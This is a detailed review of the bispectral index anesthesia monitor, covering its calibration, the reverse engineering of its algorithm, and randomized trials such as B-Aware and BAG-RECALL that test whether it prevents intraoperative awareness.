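Seventy-two healthy volunteers at four institutions each received one of four drugs: the anesthetic propofol, the anesthetic isoflurane, the sedative midazolam, or the opioid alfentanil. The researchers raised the dose in steps and held each for at least ten minutes. At every step they recorded the index, gave the volunteer a picture or word to remember, and scored the volunteer's responsiveness, starting with a normal speaking voice and working up to shaking or a hard squeeze of the shoulder muscle. They classed anyone who no longer responded to speech as unconscious. Volunteers had to be able to move and speak,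 so none could be paralyzed. Schuller and Ly note that the studies used to calibrate depth monitors typically involve unparalyzed volunteers.

Under propofol, the index tracked responsiveness more closely than the drug's concentration in the blood did (correlations of 0.88 and 0.78, ignoring sign). For a pair of volunteers, one conscious and one unconscious, its values would put them in the correct order about 89% of the time for midazolam and 98% for propofol. The relation between the index and responsiveness was similar for propofol, midazolam and isoflurane, so a single scale could serve for all three. The pooled results exclude alfentanil because nobody who received it lost consciousness.

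Half of the volunteers were unresponsive at a reading of about 65, and 95% at about 50. A logistic curve through those two points implies that roughly a quarter would still respond to a voice at 60, the top of the target range for surgery. Memory failed at higher readings than responsiveness did. At 86, half of the volunteers could neither recall nor recognize what they had been shown, and 95% could do neither at 64. Keeping the reading below 60 was therefore more likely to prevent memories than responses. Surgical patients usually receive several drugs together, and the first studies of such combinations suggested that patients stop responding at slightly higher readings than the volunteers did.

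Some of the study's methods favored the index. The researchers excluded readings taken just after they had roused a volunteer, because these would have blurred the relation between dose and response, but surgery rouses patients in a similar way. They also used the recordings to build a new version of the index, 3.0, and reported its performance on the same volunteers. The older version, which had been running live, did about as well, so the circularity is less of a concern.

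Version 3.0 drew on 1,223 stretches of EEG from 215 patients and volunteers. The designers divided these into three groups, one to fit candidate formulas, one to compare them, and one for a final check. They then ran the best formula on more than 1,000 hours of recordings. This makes it unlikely that the formula fit the data by chance. But the procedure can only produce an index that reproduces the assessments in the database, which recorded whether people responded rather than whether they were having experiences.

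Schuller and Ly contrast the index with a pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in the blood by a known physical principle. A BIS of 50 means only that the EEG resembles those of people in the training data who had a certain level of sedation. The index also leaves out much of what anesthesia does. A large dose of propofol and a large dose of the gas sevoflurane can both bring it into the low 20s, but the patient on propofol alone will still move when the surgeon cuts.

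The index is also less sensitive to dose than a scale from 0 to 100 suggests. *Das prozessierte EEG zur personalisierten Dosierung von Anästhetika während Allgemeinanästhesie* (Lersch, Zingg and colleagues, 2023), a German review, describes an S-shaped curve for depth monitors in general. As the dose rises, the index drops steeply around the loss of consciousness, stays nearly level over a wide range of doses, and drops again when burst suppression begins. At the low-dose end of that range, a small reduction in dose can wake the patient.

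### Taking the monitor apart

Anesthetists still did not know what the code did with a particular patient's EEG. Christopher Connor found out by taking apart an older model, the A-2000. Its designers had left debugging connections on the circuit board, and he used them to copy out the program as machine code. He then recreated the monitor's processing chip in software and altered the program so it would run without the rest of the hardware. By 2021 he could run the original code on any EEG recording.

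To check the copy, Connor recorded a sleeping 13-year-old with a newer BIS monitor. Children's readings vary widely during natural sleep and can fall to levels usually seen under anesthesia, so the recording covered much of the scale without any drugs. The copy's readings correlated with the monitor's at 0.94, about as closely as the manufacturer's own versions correlate with each other. When he added white noise, which has equal power at every frequency, the readings rose and flattened out.

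Running the monitor's code did not explain how it works, so Connor followed its execution step by step on EEGs from 12 surgical patients and rewrote it in a readable language (*Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia*, 2022). His version, ibis, is practically indistinguishable from the monitor, with a correlation of 0.997 and an average difference of a quarter of a point. He also wrote a simplified version, openibis, which has only 64 lines and correlates with the monitor at 0.94. Its individual readings scatter far more widely (±12 points, against ±2.6 for ibis), so it is better suited to research on many recordings than to judging one patient at one moment.

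Connor's main finding was that the index does not appear to use bispectral analysis at all. Its most important components depend on the low-gamma band, the fast waves at the top of the range it analyzes. Humphreys summarizes the calculation as three separate scores:

- The sedation score compares the power at 11–20 Hz with the power at 30–47 Hz.
- The general anesthesia score compares the power at 40–47 Hz with the power across the whole spectrum.
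- The burst suppression score depends on how much of the recording is flat.

The code mixes the three, and the lowest generally prevails. The sedation score is essentially the relative beta ratio, because a difference in decibels is the logarithm of a ratio. The general anesthesia score covers the same frequencies as SyncFastSlow but uses ordinary power and does not test phase.

This contradicts the designers' published description, which included a bispectral feature called SyncFastSlow. Lee and colleagues had already doubted that description because bispectral analysis takes a lot of computing power and the monitor never outputs SyncFastSlow. Connor studied the A-2000, and newer models run later versions of the code, so his results are less certain for those models.

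The disassembly also revealed a mistake. According to Humphreys, if the EEG stays flat for three minutes, the monitor gives a spectral edge frequency of 30 Hz, the top of the range, which an anesthetist would normally associate with an active cortex. The error affects a secondary number, and the index itself would be near 0, but nobody outside the company could have found the cause while the code was secret.

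Researchers now use the open versions. *The relationship of bispectral index values to conscious state* describes a study that used openibis to calculate the index for 1,381 EEG recordings from 70 volunteers. Connor (2025), in *OpenBSR*, added an open method for burst suppression that agrees with the monitor's. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, still call BIS a widely used black box. They point out that clinicians will act on a number they can't explain if there is enough evidence that doing so helps patients.

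### A statistical copy, and a worked example

Without opening the monitor, Lee and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict the index it displayed. They used recordings from 5,427 operations at Seoul National University Hospital, with more than 31 million readings. They fitted the formula to 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest.

In a histogram of all the readings, the counts changed abruptly at 41, 61 and 78. The researchers took these as the points where the monitor switches equations, and added a boundary at 21 from earlier work. They trained a decision tree to choose the range and fitted a separate equation to each one. The final model did not use bispectral values.

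| Range of BIS | Condition | Burst suppression (per %) | Spectral edge (per Hz) | Beta ratio (per unit) | EMG (per dB) | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78–98 | EMG or spectral edge high; beta ratio −0.7 or more | −1.97 | 0.88 | 7.89 | −0.07 | 65.2 |
| 61–78 | EMG or spectral edge high; beta ratio below −0.7 | −1.43 | 2.55 | 4.26 | 0.41 | 5.3 |
| 41–61 | EMG and spectral edge low; edge at least 14.8 Hz and burst suppression 2.1% or less | −3.01 | 3.84 | −8.70 | 0.96 | −57.6 |
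| 21–41 | EMG and spectral edge low; edge under 14.8 Hz or burst suppression over 2.1% | −0.42 | 0.91 | 3.06 | 0.04 | 29.9 |
| 0–21 | Burst suppression over 49.8% | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 42.1 |

In this table, "low" means an EMG under 34.2 decibels and a spectral edge under 20.2 Hz. On patients it had not seen, the model's median error was 4.1 points, and it chose the right range 86% of the time. It is least accurate for BIS values between 21 and 41, probably because it lacks the secret QUAZI index.

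Consider a patient with no burst suppression, a spectral edge of 19 Hz and a beta ratio of −0.9, whose forehead muscles give an EMG of 45 decibels. The EMG is above 34.2, so the patient belongs in one of the top two ranges, and the beta ratio puts them in the 61–78 range:

BIS = (2.55 × 19) + (4.26 × −0.9) + (0.41 × 45) + 5.3 ≈ 68

Now suppose that the EMG falls to 28 decibels and everything else stays the same. Both EMG and spectral edge are now low, so the model uses the equation for 41–61:

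BIS = (3.84 × 19) + (−8.70 × −0.9) + (0.96 × 28) − 57.6 ≈ 50

The predicted reading drops by 18 points, from above the target range to the middle of it, although none of the quantities meant to describe the brain has changed. About 8 of those points come from the switch between equations at 34.2 decibels, and the other 10 come from the EMG terms within the equations. The 17-decibel fall in EMG is a fiftyfold reduction in muscle power. Humphreys gives 30 decibels as the most a fully paralyzed patient should show, so 28 is plausible after a paralyzing drug.

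The example shows how the statistical model behaves, and the product's code may behave differently. Morimoto's simpler rule would give 77 for the first case, where Lee's equation gives 68. The EMG hardly varied among the readings from 21 to 61, so little data supports the large EMG coefficient in the 41–61 range. In a real patient, the other inputs would change too. Muscle adds power at 30–47 Hz, so paralysis would lower the beta ratio. Oddly, a lower ratio raises the index in the 41–61 equation, by 1.7 points for every 0.2. Losing muscle activity between 20 and 30 Hz could also lower the spectral edge, and each 1 Hz drop in the edge lowers the index by 3.8 points.

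Lee and colleagues argue that if the spectral edge is below 20.2 Hz and the EMG is above 34.2 decibels, the anesthetist can attribute a high index to returning muscle activity and rule out awareness. The first case in the example meets both conditions. But they had no data on whether any patient was conscious, so they can show that the index depends on muscle activity in this situation, but not that the patient is asleep.

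### How muscle activity gets into the index

Researchers disagree about whether the index is meant to include the EMG. When Messner and colleagues gave awake volunteers a paralyzing drug, the index fell, and they concluded that muscle activity is a substantial part of it. *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025) also describes BIS and a rival monitor, Entropy, as requiring the EMG. But *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, a newsletter article for anesthetists, points out that Connor's reconstruction contains no deliberate EMG input. The code analyzes frequencies up to 47 Hz, and muscle activity happens to fall partly in that range. StatPearls and Lersch and colleagues also attribute the effect of paralyzing drugs to this overlap.

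The model from Seoul uses EMG to predict the index, but EMG would improve the prediction whether the monitor read the 70–110 Hz band directly or muscle activity merely raised the power at 40–47 Hz at the same time. The model therefore cannot show which is true. Connor's evidence is better on this point because he could trace what the code does with its input.

But the index can depend on muscle activity even if its code never mentions it. Schuller and Ly write that most of the activity above 20 Hz in an awake person's recording comes from resting muscle tone. Most of the decline in fast activity under anesthesia comes from the loss of that tone, which happens even without a paralyzing drug. The designers looked for features of the recording that separated responsive people from unresponsive ones. Fast activity at the forehead did this very well in people who could move, but the regression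 could not separate the cortex's contribution from that of the muscles.

Lichtenfeld, Kratzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Electromyographic on Electroencephalogram-Based Monitoring*, isolated the effect of muscle activity. They recorded EEGs from anesthetized, paralyzed patients and muscle activity from the forearms of 18 healthy volunteers, who either squeezed a grip strengthener or relaxed. They then added the muscle signal to the EEG at various strengths and played the mixtures into BIS and two other monitors. BIS rose significantly even though the brain signal was identical each time, and even when the muscle signal came from relaxed arms. At high strengths, the monitors reported invalid values. This result is expected under both accounts, since muscle activity raises the number whether it enters through a separate channel or through the fast end of the EEG.

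The fix depends on which account is right. If EMG were a separate term in the formula, the manufacturer could remove it and recalibrate. If EMG enters through the 40–47 Hz band, removing it means either separating two signals at the same frequencies or giving up the band the index depends on most.

Muscle activity can be interference in one patient and useful to the index in another, though *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* finds these two ideas hard to reconcile. In an unconscious patient with a tense brow, muscle activity pushes the reading too high, and paralysis corrects it. But the same activity helps keep a conscious patient's reading high, and paralysis removes it. The article also cites two studies in which the paralyzing drug mivacurium made little difference to readings that were already between 40 and 50 under propofol, presumably because little muscle activity remained to remove.

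## The B-Aware trial: how the monitor came to be trusted

Aspect Medical Systems first sold the bispectral index as a way to give patients less anesthetic. Its founder, Nassib Chamoun, told the trade magazine MDDI (2004) that officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had wanted to know the value of measuring consciousness. The company answered that anesthetists who followed the index gave less of the drug, so patients recovered faster and went home sooner. The FDA cleared the index for sale in October 1996.

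Doctors soon credited the monitor with reducing awareness, too. In the University of Washington press release *Wake up during surgery chances are reduced* (1997), the anesthesiologist Bowdle said his hospital would use the monitor even if it saved no money, because it reduced awareness and shortened recovery. No randomized trial had tested its effect on awareness, and there was some reason to expect it to increase awareness, since patients who get less anesthetic are more likely to wake unless the index correctly identifies those who need less.

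Berger-Estilita, Absalom and Gelb (2026), in *Making brain monitoring routine*, recall that the marketing of the late 1990s often implied that clinical signs alone were not enough for safe practice, which many academic anesthetists resented. O'Connor and colleagues (2001), in *BIS monitoring to prevent awareness during general anesthesia*, wrote that the monitor had not been proven to prevent awareness. They calculated that if awareness occurred in 1 patient in 100, a trial would need 1,000 to 4,000 patients, and preventing one case would cost about $2,000. At 1 in 20,000, roughly the rate NAP5 later found, the trial would need 200,000 to 800,000 patients, and preventing one case would cost $400,000.

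Two Australian anesthetists, Leslie and Myles, wrote in 2001 that the monitor's costs would be justified if a well-designed trial proved its benefit, and they were already running such a trial.

### The trial

Myles, Leslie, McNeil and colleagues (2004) reported the B-Aware trial in *Bispectral index monitoring to prevent awareness during anaesthesia*. The trial enrolled only patients at high risk of awareness, so that enough cases would occur. The risk factors included cesarean section, high-risk heart surgery, trauma with heavy blood loss, heavy drinking, long-term use of opioids or sedatives, and a previous episode of awareness. All the patients were due to have general anesthesia with a paralyzing drug. Hospitals in Australia, New Zealand, Hong Kong, Thailand and Britain took part between September 2000 and December 2002.

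A computer assigned 2,503 patients at random to BIS-guided anesthesia or routine care. All were to wear the forehead sensor, but staff switched the monitor on only in the BIS group. Anesthetists in that group adjusted the drugs to keep the index between 40 and 60 from the insertion of the breathing tube until the surgeon began closing the wound. The monitor's alarms were off by default and stayed off in most cases.

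Interviewers who did not know which group a patient was in asked about awareness 2–6 hours, 24–36 hours, and 30 days after surgery. Three experienced anesthetists, who also did not know the group, judged each report. They confirmed a case if all three called it awareness, or if two did and the third called it possible awareness. After cancellations and withdrawals, 2,463 patients remained in the analysis. Of these, 65 never gave an interview, mostly because they were critically ill or had died.

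| Outcome | BIS-guided (1,225 patients) | Routine care (1,238 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed awareness | 2 | 11 | 0.022 |
| Confirmed, leaving out awareness during intubation | 1 | 10 | 0.012 |
| Confirmed, leaving out patients who recalled events but no pain | 2 | 9 | 0.065 |
| Confirmed or possible awareness | 22 | 27 | 0.49 |
| Dreaming during surgery | 62 | 83 | 0.079 |

The top row shows the well-known result, an 82% reduction in risk. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 98%, so the monitor might prevent one case in six or nearly all of them. Myles and colleagues calculated that anesthetists would have to monitor 138 such patients to prevent one case (95% confidence interval 77 to 641), at a cost of about $2,200.

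The confirmed cases resemble those in NAP5. A woman having part of her pancreas removed heard the anesthetist say her blood pressure was very low, felt pain in her abdomen, and could not move. A lung transplant patient listened to the staff talk about the war in Afghanistan and disagreed with them.

The monitor gave a warning in one of the BIS group's two cases of awareness but not in the other. A man having his throat and airway examined felt cold metal in his mouth and tried to shout while the index stood at 79–82, but the anesthetist did not act on the high reading in time. A woman having heart surgery heard voices and the saw cutting her breastbone, and felt some pain, while the index read 55–59, which was inside the target range. Myles and colleagues suggested that keeping the index below 55 might be safer, but called the idea speculative.

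The Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists, two hospital research funds and a philanthropic body gave grants for the trial, as listed in the college's *B-Aware trial*. Aspect lent equipment, gave some unrestricted money, and had paid Leslie's travel and conference expenses. According to the published paper, the sponsors had no part in the design, analysis or writing.

The anesthetists could not be blind to the group, and they may have been more careful with patients who did not have the monitor. They gave the routine-care group slightly larger doses of midazolam and propofol, which both impair memory. That would have reduced awareness in the routine-care group and made the monitor look less effective. Among patients who received gas, the median concentration was 0.57 MAC with the monitor and 0.61 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The monitored patients therefore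 had fewer memories of surgery on about the same amount of anesthetic, or a little less. If the effect is real, the index must have helped anesthetists give the drug to the patients who needed it, when they needed it.

### What thirteen cases can show

The result depends on 13 people. If the monitor made no difference, each was about equally likely to have been in either group, like 13 tosses of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2, in either direction, is 184 in 8,192, or about 2.2%, which is the trial's p-value.

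Moving one case from the routine group to the BIS group makes the split 10 to 3 and raises the p-value to 0.09, above the conventional 0.05 limit for statistical significance. Moving two makes it 9 to 4, with a p-value of 0.27 and a reduction in awareness of 55% instead of 82%. In the trial's own analysis (third row of the table), leaving out two of the routine-care cases was also enough to lose significance.

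The committee's decisions could have had a similar effect. It left 36 reports unconfirmed, 20 from the BIS group and 16 from routine care. One BIS patient had heard monitor beeps during heart surgery and another had felt pressure in her throat, and neither had been able to move. If the committee had confirmed only those two reports, the count would have been 11 to 4 and the p-value about 0.12. But the routine group had similar borderline reports, and a more generous committee would presumably have confirmed some of those too.

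With 13 cases, 11 to 2 is the least uneven split that counts as significant, so the trial could not have shown a significant reduction of less than about 82%. If the monitor really halves the risk, a trial with 13 cases would reach significance only about one time in seven, and would then show a reduction of 82% or more. A significant result from so few cases is therefore likely to exaggerate the benefit, even if the monitor works.

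The number of patients needed depends mainly on how rare awareness is and how much of it the monitor prevents. A standard approximation for rare events is

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of patients in each group, p₁ is the rate of awareness without the monitor and p₂ the rate with it. The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level.

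| Rate without monitor | Rate with monitor | Patients per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,065 | 2,130 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 4,700 | 9,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 | 94,000 |

Myles and colleagues planned for the top row, with 1,090 patients per group, which assumed that the monitor would prevent nine cases in ten. They took this figure from an earlier study with a very low rate of awareness under BIS, and argued that only a large effect would change practice. A trial able to detect a halving of the risk in ordinary surgical patients would need nearly 40 times as many people as B-Aware enrolled.

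### When nobody is aware

A group of patients can have no cases of awareness and still be at risk. If each patient's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This result, called the rule of three, means that after no cases in n patients, the risk could still be as high as about 3 in n, with 95% confidence.

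The American Society of Anesthesiologists describes a trial of 30 heart patients with one case of recall in the group managed by clinical signs and none in the BIS group. If the groups were the same size, no cases among 15 BIS patients is compatible with a true risk of up to about 1 in 5.

In B-Aware, the index stayed below 60 throughout for 650 of the monitored patients, and none of them had confirmed awareness. The two monitored patients who were aware both had readings above 60 at some point. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the risk for the 650 is 3/650, or about 1 in 217, which is half the rate in the routine-care group. The result is encouraging, but it cannot show that a patient who stays below 60 is safe. Showing that the risk is under 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 such patients with no cases.

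### What the comparison supports

The trial is reasonable evidence that high-risk paralyzed patients are less likely to remember their surgery if the anesthetist uses the index rather than relying on clinical signs and ordinary habits. The random assignment, blinded interviews and blinded committee strengthen this evidence. Later trials that compared the index with alarms on the exhaled gas did not find it better, as Washington University's *Device no better than cheaper alternatives for preventing intraoperative awareness* reports, but B-Aware's control group had no such protocol. More than 40% of its patients also received their anesthetic entirely by vein, so they exhaled no anesthetic gas to measure.

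B-Aware could not establish whether the index shows who is conscious, because the trial counted only patients who remembered being conscious. In each group, 62% of patients had received midazolam, which makes forgetting more likely.

The readings were also a weak guide to whether an individual patient was aware. More than 500 monitored patients had an index above 60 at some point before wound closure, and only two of them had confirmed awareness. Anesthetists presumably deepened the anesthetic for many of the others, so these figures don't give the false-alarm rate. But Myles and colleagues accepted that most patients with a reading of 60 to 70 will not be aware, since the index expresses a probability of wakefulness.

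### How the claim spread

On October 10, 2003, seven months before the *Lancet* published B-Aware, the FDA cleared a new statement of the monitor's intended use. Aspect could now say that using the index to guide drug doses "may be associated with" less awareness with recall in adults under general anesthesia or sedation. Innolitics, a consultancy, reproduces the FDA record in *Modification to EEG Monitor with BIS, Model A-2000* (2003). Aspect used a route that requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and according to the company's summary, the monitor itself had not changed.

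Aspect's evidence for the monitor came from B-Aware and two other studies. One examined sedation in intensive care. The other compared 5,057 monitored patients with 7,801 earlier patients who had no monitor, and found 78% less awareness. The two groups had surgery at different times, so other changes in care could explain some of the reduction. Aspect also cited a US study of 19,576 patients, which found one or two cases of awareness per 1,000. From that rate and 20 million anesthetics a year, Aspect estimated 20,000 to 40,000 cases and concluded that the monitor could prevent about 80% of them. The 80% figure came partly from high-risk patients, but Aspect applied it to everyone.

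In the US study, 0.18% of patients with BIS and 0.10% of those without it had awareness, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists, but the difference was not statistically significant. As in NAP5, anesthetists had chosen whom to monitor, so this is weak evidence against the device. Aspect's summary cited only the study's overall rate of awareness. The study's lead investigator, Peter Sebel, was a paid consultant for Aspect, according to *Awareness may be more common than you think*. United Press International (2003) nevertheless reported that Sebel's findings had led the FDA to broaden its approval of the monitor, in a story saying that patients wake during surgery about 100 times a day.

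Others soon described the monitor less cautiously than the FDA had. Healio's *Anesthesia monitoring technology may reduce intraop awareness* (December 2003) told doctors that monitoring had cut awareness by 82% in high-risk patients. Diagnostics & Imaging Week reported that Carol Weihrer, who had been awake during an operation, used the same figure in her campaign to promote brain monitors in general. *Aspect Medical gets FDA OK for sedated patient monitoring device* (Johns, 2004) describes the index as a number that "represents each patient's level of consciousness", and in it Chamoun calls BIS a "consciousness monitoring technology". Aspect was more careful with the device's users. The *Aspect A-2000 BIS User manual* (2006) advises against relying on the index alone.

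In October 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sent them an alert titled *Preventing, and managing the impact of, anesthesia awareness*. The commission repeated the estimate of 20,000 to 40,000 cases a year and quoted the FDA's wording as something the agency had "determined". It also wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to define the monitors' role. It asked hospitals to adopt a policy on awareness, identify patients at higher risk, use the monitoring they had effectively, and follow up with patients afterwards, but it did not tell them to buy the monitors. The commission retired the alert in 2016 (PSNet, *Preventing, and managing the impact of, anesthesia awareness*, 2016).

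The American Society of Anesthesiologists examined the evidence in more detail in an advisory that its delegates approved in October 2005 and the society published in April 2006. The task force concluded that brain monitoring was "not routinely indicated" and left the decision to the anesthetist in each case. It judged that one trial was not enough to justify requiring monitoring, even for high-risk patients. It added that a given index value may not correspond to a given depth of anesthesia, and that keeping the index low to prevent awareness could endanger patients in other ways.

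Financial interests do not explain this caution. Of the consultants the task force surveyed, 54% had received money from a monitor maker or had a financial interest in one, as had two of the task force's ten members. The consultants still disagreed with monitoring everyone and, just as clearly, with monitoring no one. They favored monitoring for patients at higher risk and for intravenous anesthesia.

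The advisory was open to different readings. AORN's *Mind Reader?*, an article for operating-room staff, called it a tepid endorsement and reported that 58% of readers surveyed did not want a monitor in every operating room. FDAnews' *Physicians Adopt Brain Monitoring Policy* said it included support for a device that reduces awareness. Sales grew anyway. About 19,500 BIS monitors and modules were in place worldwide at the end of 2003, and NS Medical Devices puts the number at more than 56,000 at the end of 2008.

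Berger-Estilita and colleagues, who want EEG monitoring to be standard, think presenting the index as a detector of consciousness raised expectations the index could not meet. They also see a double standard, because pulse oximeters became routine without large trials showing that they save lives, and regulators clear new ones on accuracy alone. But manufacturers can check an oximeter's accuracy against a blood sample, and they have no comparable check for consciousness.

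## B-Unaware, BAG-RECALL and Michigan: the monitor against measuring the gas

B-Aware compared the bispectral index with anesthetists' usual practice, but did not test it against a cheaper alternative. Anesthetists who use gas can already see its concentration in the patient's breath, and an alarm on that reading adds no cost. Between 2008 and 2012, Michael Avidan of Washington University in St. Louis, George Mashour of the University of Michigan and their colleagues published three randomized trials comparing the index with such an alarm. The index did not prevent significantly more awareness than the alarm in any of them.

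Avidan, Palanca and colleagues give another possible explanation for B-Aware's result in *Protocol for the BAG-RECALL clinical trial*. Anesthetists in B-Aware's monitored group had to record the index at set intervals, which may have kept them thinking about awareness. The anesthetists giving routine care had no similar task. In the new trials, both groups had an alarm.

### B-Unaware

Avidan's team reported B-Unaware in *Anesthesia awareness and the bispectral index* (2008). They randomly assigned 2,000 high-risk patients, all due to receive an anesthetic gas, to a BIS group or a gas group. An alarm sounded in the BIS group when the index left the range from 40 to 60, and in the gas group when the end-tidal concentration left the range from 0.7 to 1.3 MAC. Interviewers asked patients about awareness within a day of surgery, again within three days, and at 30 days.

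B-Unaware found two cases of definite awareness among 967 patients in the BIS group and two among 974 in the gas group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.56 to 0.57 percentage points. This excludes a benefit over the gas alarm as large as the 0.74-point advantage of BIS over routine care in B-Aware. The interval is still wide for so rare an event, because 0.57 points is nearly 6 cases per 1,000 patients and only about 2 per 1,000 had definite awareness.

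The index was above 60 in one of the four definite cases, and the gas was below 0.7 MAC in three of them. According to a WFSA tutorial on the index, the reading was below 60 when the patient was probably awake in most of the definite or possible cases.

Low gas readings were also common in patients who had no awareness, which weakens the evidence that the gas reading is the better warning sign. The average concentration was about 0.81 MAC, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. If patients' averages followed a bell curve, nearly a third were below 0.7, and three or more of the four aware patients would fall in that group by chance about one time in ten.

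The protocol did not reduce gas use either, although Aspect had first sold the index as a way to do so. Patients in the BIS group averaged 0.81 MAC and those in the gas group 0.82.

### BAG-RECALL

The next trial was three times as large. Avidan and his colleagues designed it to detect a fall in awareness from 5 cases per 1,000 high-risk patients to 1 per 1,000. They thought a smaller benefit would probably not justify the price of the disposable sensors. Aspect did not supply money or monitors for the trial.

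Every patient wore the forehead sensor, but in the gas group the screen did not show the index. The alarm limits were the same as in B-Unaware. Anesthetists in the BIS group could also see the gas concentration, without an alarm, so they had more information than those in the gas group. A sign on each anesthesia machine reminded staff to check the reading and consider whether the patient might be awake.

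*Prevention of intraoperative awareness in a high-risk surgical population* (Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of 6,041 patients at three medical centers. Among the patients interviewed, definite awareness occurred in 7 of 2,861 in the BIS group and 2 of 2,852 in the gas group. With nine cases, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if the two protocols prevented awareness equally well.

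With possible cases included, the BIS group had 19 cases and the gas group had 8. The difference was 0.38 percentage points, and its confidence interval (0.03 to 0.74) just excludes zero. This is some evidence that the gas alarm worked better, but the team designed the trial to test only whether the index was superior, and possible cases are by definition doubtful.

The gas group had 0.7 cases of awareness per 1,000 patients, far fewer than the 5 the planners expected. The group had only two definite cases, so even a perfect monitor couldn't have shown the benefit the trial was designed to detect.

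Patients in the two groups also received about the same amount of anesthetic. A follow-up analysis of B-Unaware and BAG-RECALL, *Postoperative recovery with bispectral index versus anesthetic concentration-guided protocols* (2013), found no advantage to using the index in how soon patients were ready to leave the recovery area, how long they spent in intensive care, or how often they had nausea or severe pain.

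### The Michigan trial

Both of those trials enrolled patients at high risk of awareness, who are a minority. Mashour, Tremper and Avidan (2009) argued in *Protocol for the "Michigan Awareness Control Study"* that the index needed a test in the general surgical population before it was used on everyone. In B-Aware, 138 patients had to be monitored to prevent one case. That number would be much higher among ordinary patients, and so would the cost of preventing each case.

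The trial enrolled more than 21,000 adults at three University of Michigan hospitals, whatever their risk of awareness. Software alerted the anesthetist if the BIS index rose above 60 in one group, or if the gas fell below 0.5 MAC in the other. The team stopped the trial early because an interim analysis showed that continuing was very unlikely to reveal a difference. The results, published in 2012, were 8 definite cases of awareness among 9,460 patients in the BIS group and 11 among 9,376 in the gas group (p = 0.48).

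The comparison was weaker than it appears from those numbers. According to the WFSA tutorial, 36% of the patients in the BIS group, about 3,400 people, had no index data on record, so the software could not have protected them.

The gap accidentally created a group of patients with no working alarm. In a post hoc analysis, definite or possible awareness was 4.7 times as common in patients without an intervention as in patients with the BIS protocol (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 13.1). This is the only sign from the three trials that an index alarm is better than no alarm. But these patients were not randomly assigned to go without one. A team that leaves off the sensor may be dealing with an emergency or be less careful in other ways.

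| Trial | Patients | Definite or confirmed awareness, BIS group | Definite or confirmed awareness, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware | High risk, gas or intravenous | 2 of 1,225 (0.16%) | 11 of 1,238 (0.89%), routine care |
| B-Unaware | High risk, gas | 2 of 967 (0.21%) | 2 of 974 (0.21%), gas alarm |
| BAG-RECALL | High risk, gas | 7 of 2,861 (0.24%) | 2 of 2,852 (0.07%), gas alarm |
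| Michigan | All adults | 8 of 9,460 (0.08%) | 11 of 9,376 (0.12%), gas alarm |

Across the three high-risk trials, the awareness rate hardly changed in the index groups but fell from 0.89% to 0.21% and then 0.07% in the comparison groups. Comparing across trials is risky because the hospitals, the drugs and the panels that judged the reports all differed. Still, the simplest reading is that the index performed much the same each time and that B-Aware's routine care was easy to improve on.

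The three trials that compared the index with gas monitoring had a total of 17 definite cases of awareness among 13,288 patients with the index and 15 among 13,202 with the gas alarm. A 2019 review by Lewis, Pritchard and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical trials, used more careful methods and reached almost the same result. Across five trials and 26,572 patients, the odds of awareness with the index were 1.13 times those with gas monitoring. The confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 2.26, so the index might cut the odds by nearly half or more than double them.

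The Cochrane team also pooled 27 trials, with 9,765 patients, that compared the index with clinical signs. In these trials, the index cut awareness from about nine cases per 1,000 patients to three. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because only five of the 27 trials recorded any cases.

### Why measuring the dose works so well

One would expect a reading from the brain to be more useful than one from the lungs, because the drug acts in the brain and patients differ in how much of it they need.

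Arithmetic partly explains these results. Half of people stop responding to a voice at about a third of MAC. Individual requirements usually fall within about 50% of that median, so most people stop responding by about 0.5 MAC. An alarm set at 0.7 MAC goes off before the gas falls that far. The real margin is smaller, because surgery rouses people more than a voice does and the concentration in the brain can lag behind that in the breath. But the margin is still enough for most patients, without any information about their brains.

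The trials also counted only the patients who remembered being conscious, and anesthetic gases block memory at lower concentrations than those that abolish consciousness. Avidan and his colleagues had noted that 0.7 MAC may be enough to suppress the formation of emotionally charged memories. Either alarm, gas or index, could therefore do well in these trials even if some patients were briefly awake without triggering it.

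Awareness often happens because the patient is not getting the drug, as when the vaporizer is empty or someone forgot to turn it on. A gas analyzer detects this within a few breaths, without anyone having to infer the patient's mental state. The index can detect it only after the EEG has changed and the change shows up in the averaged signal.

The index should add a warning about the unusual patient who is awake on a dose that would be enough for most people, but its ability to do this is limited. Depth indices stay nearly level over much of the range of doses used in surgery, and people lose responsiveness at quite different readings. Forehead muscles also contribute to the index, which makes it less direct than it appears. Because the index is a noisy measure of the drug's effect, measuring the dose precisely can be as good a guide.

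Finally, the two protocols led to similar treatment. If both groups receive the same average dose, the index can help only by shifting drug from patients who have plenty to those who have too little, and very few patients had too little.

### Objections to the comparison

Berger-Estilita and colleagues dispute that these trials count against EEG monitoring. They regard both the index and the gas concentration as noisy stand-ins for the drug's effect on the brain, with thresholds that vary from person to person. Two rough methods that give similar results may both be useful, so the lack of a difference doesn't show that the EEG adds nothing.

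This is right, and the Cochrane interval allows for a real benefit, but that isn't evidence of one. Studies of 26,000 patients have not shown that a depth monitor adds anything for an anesthetist who already has a gas alarm.

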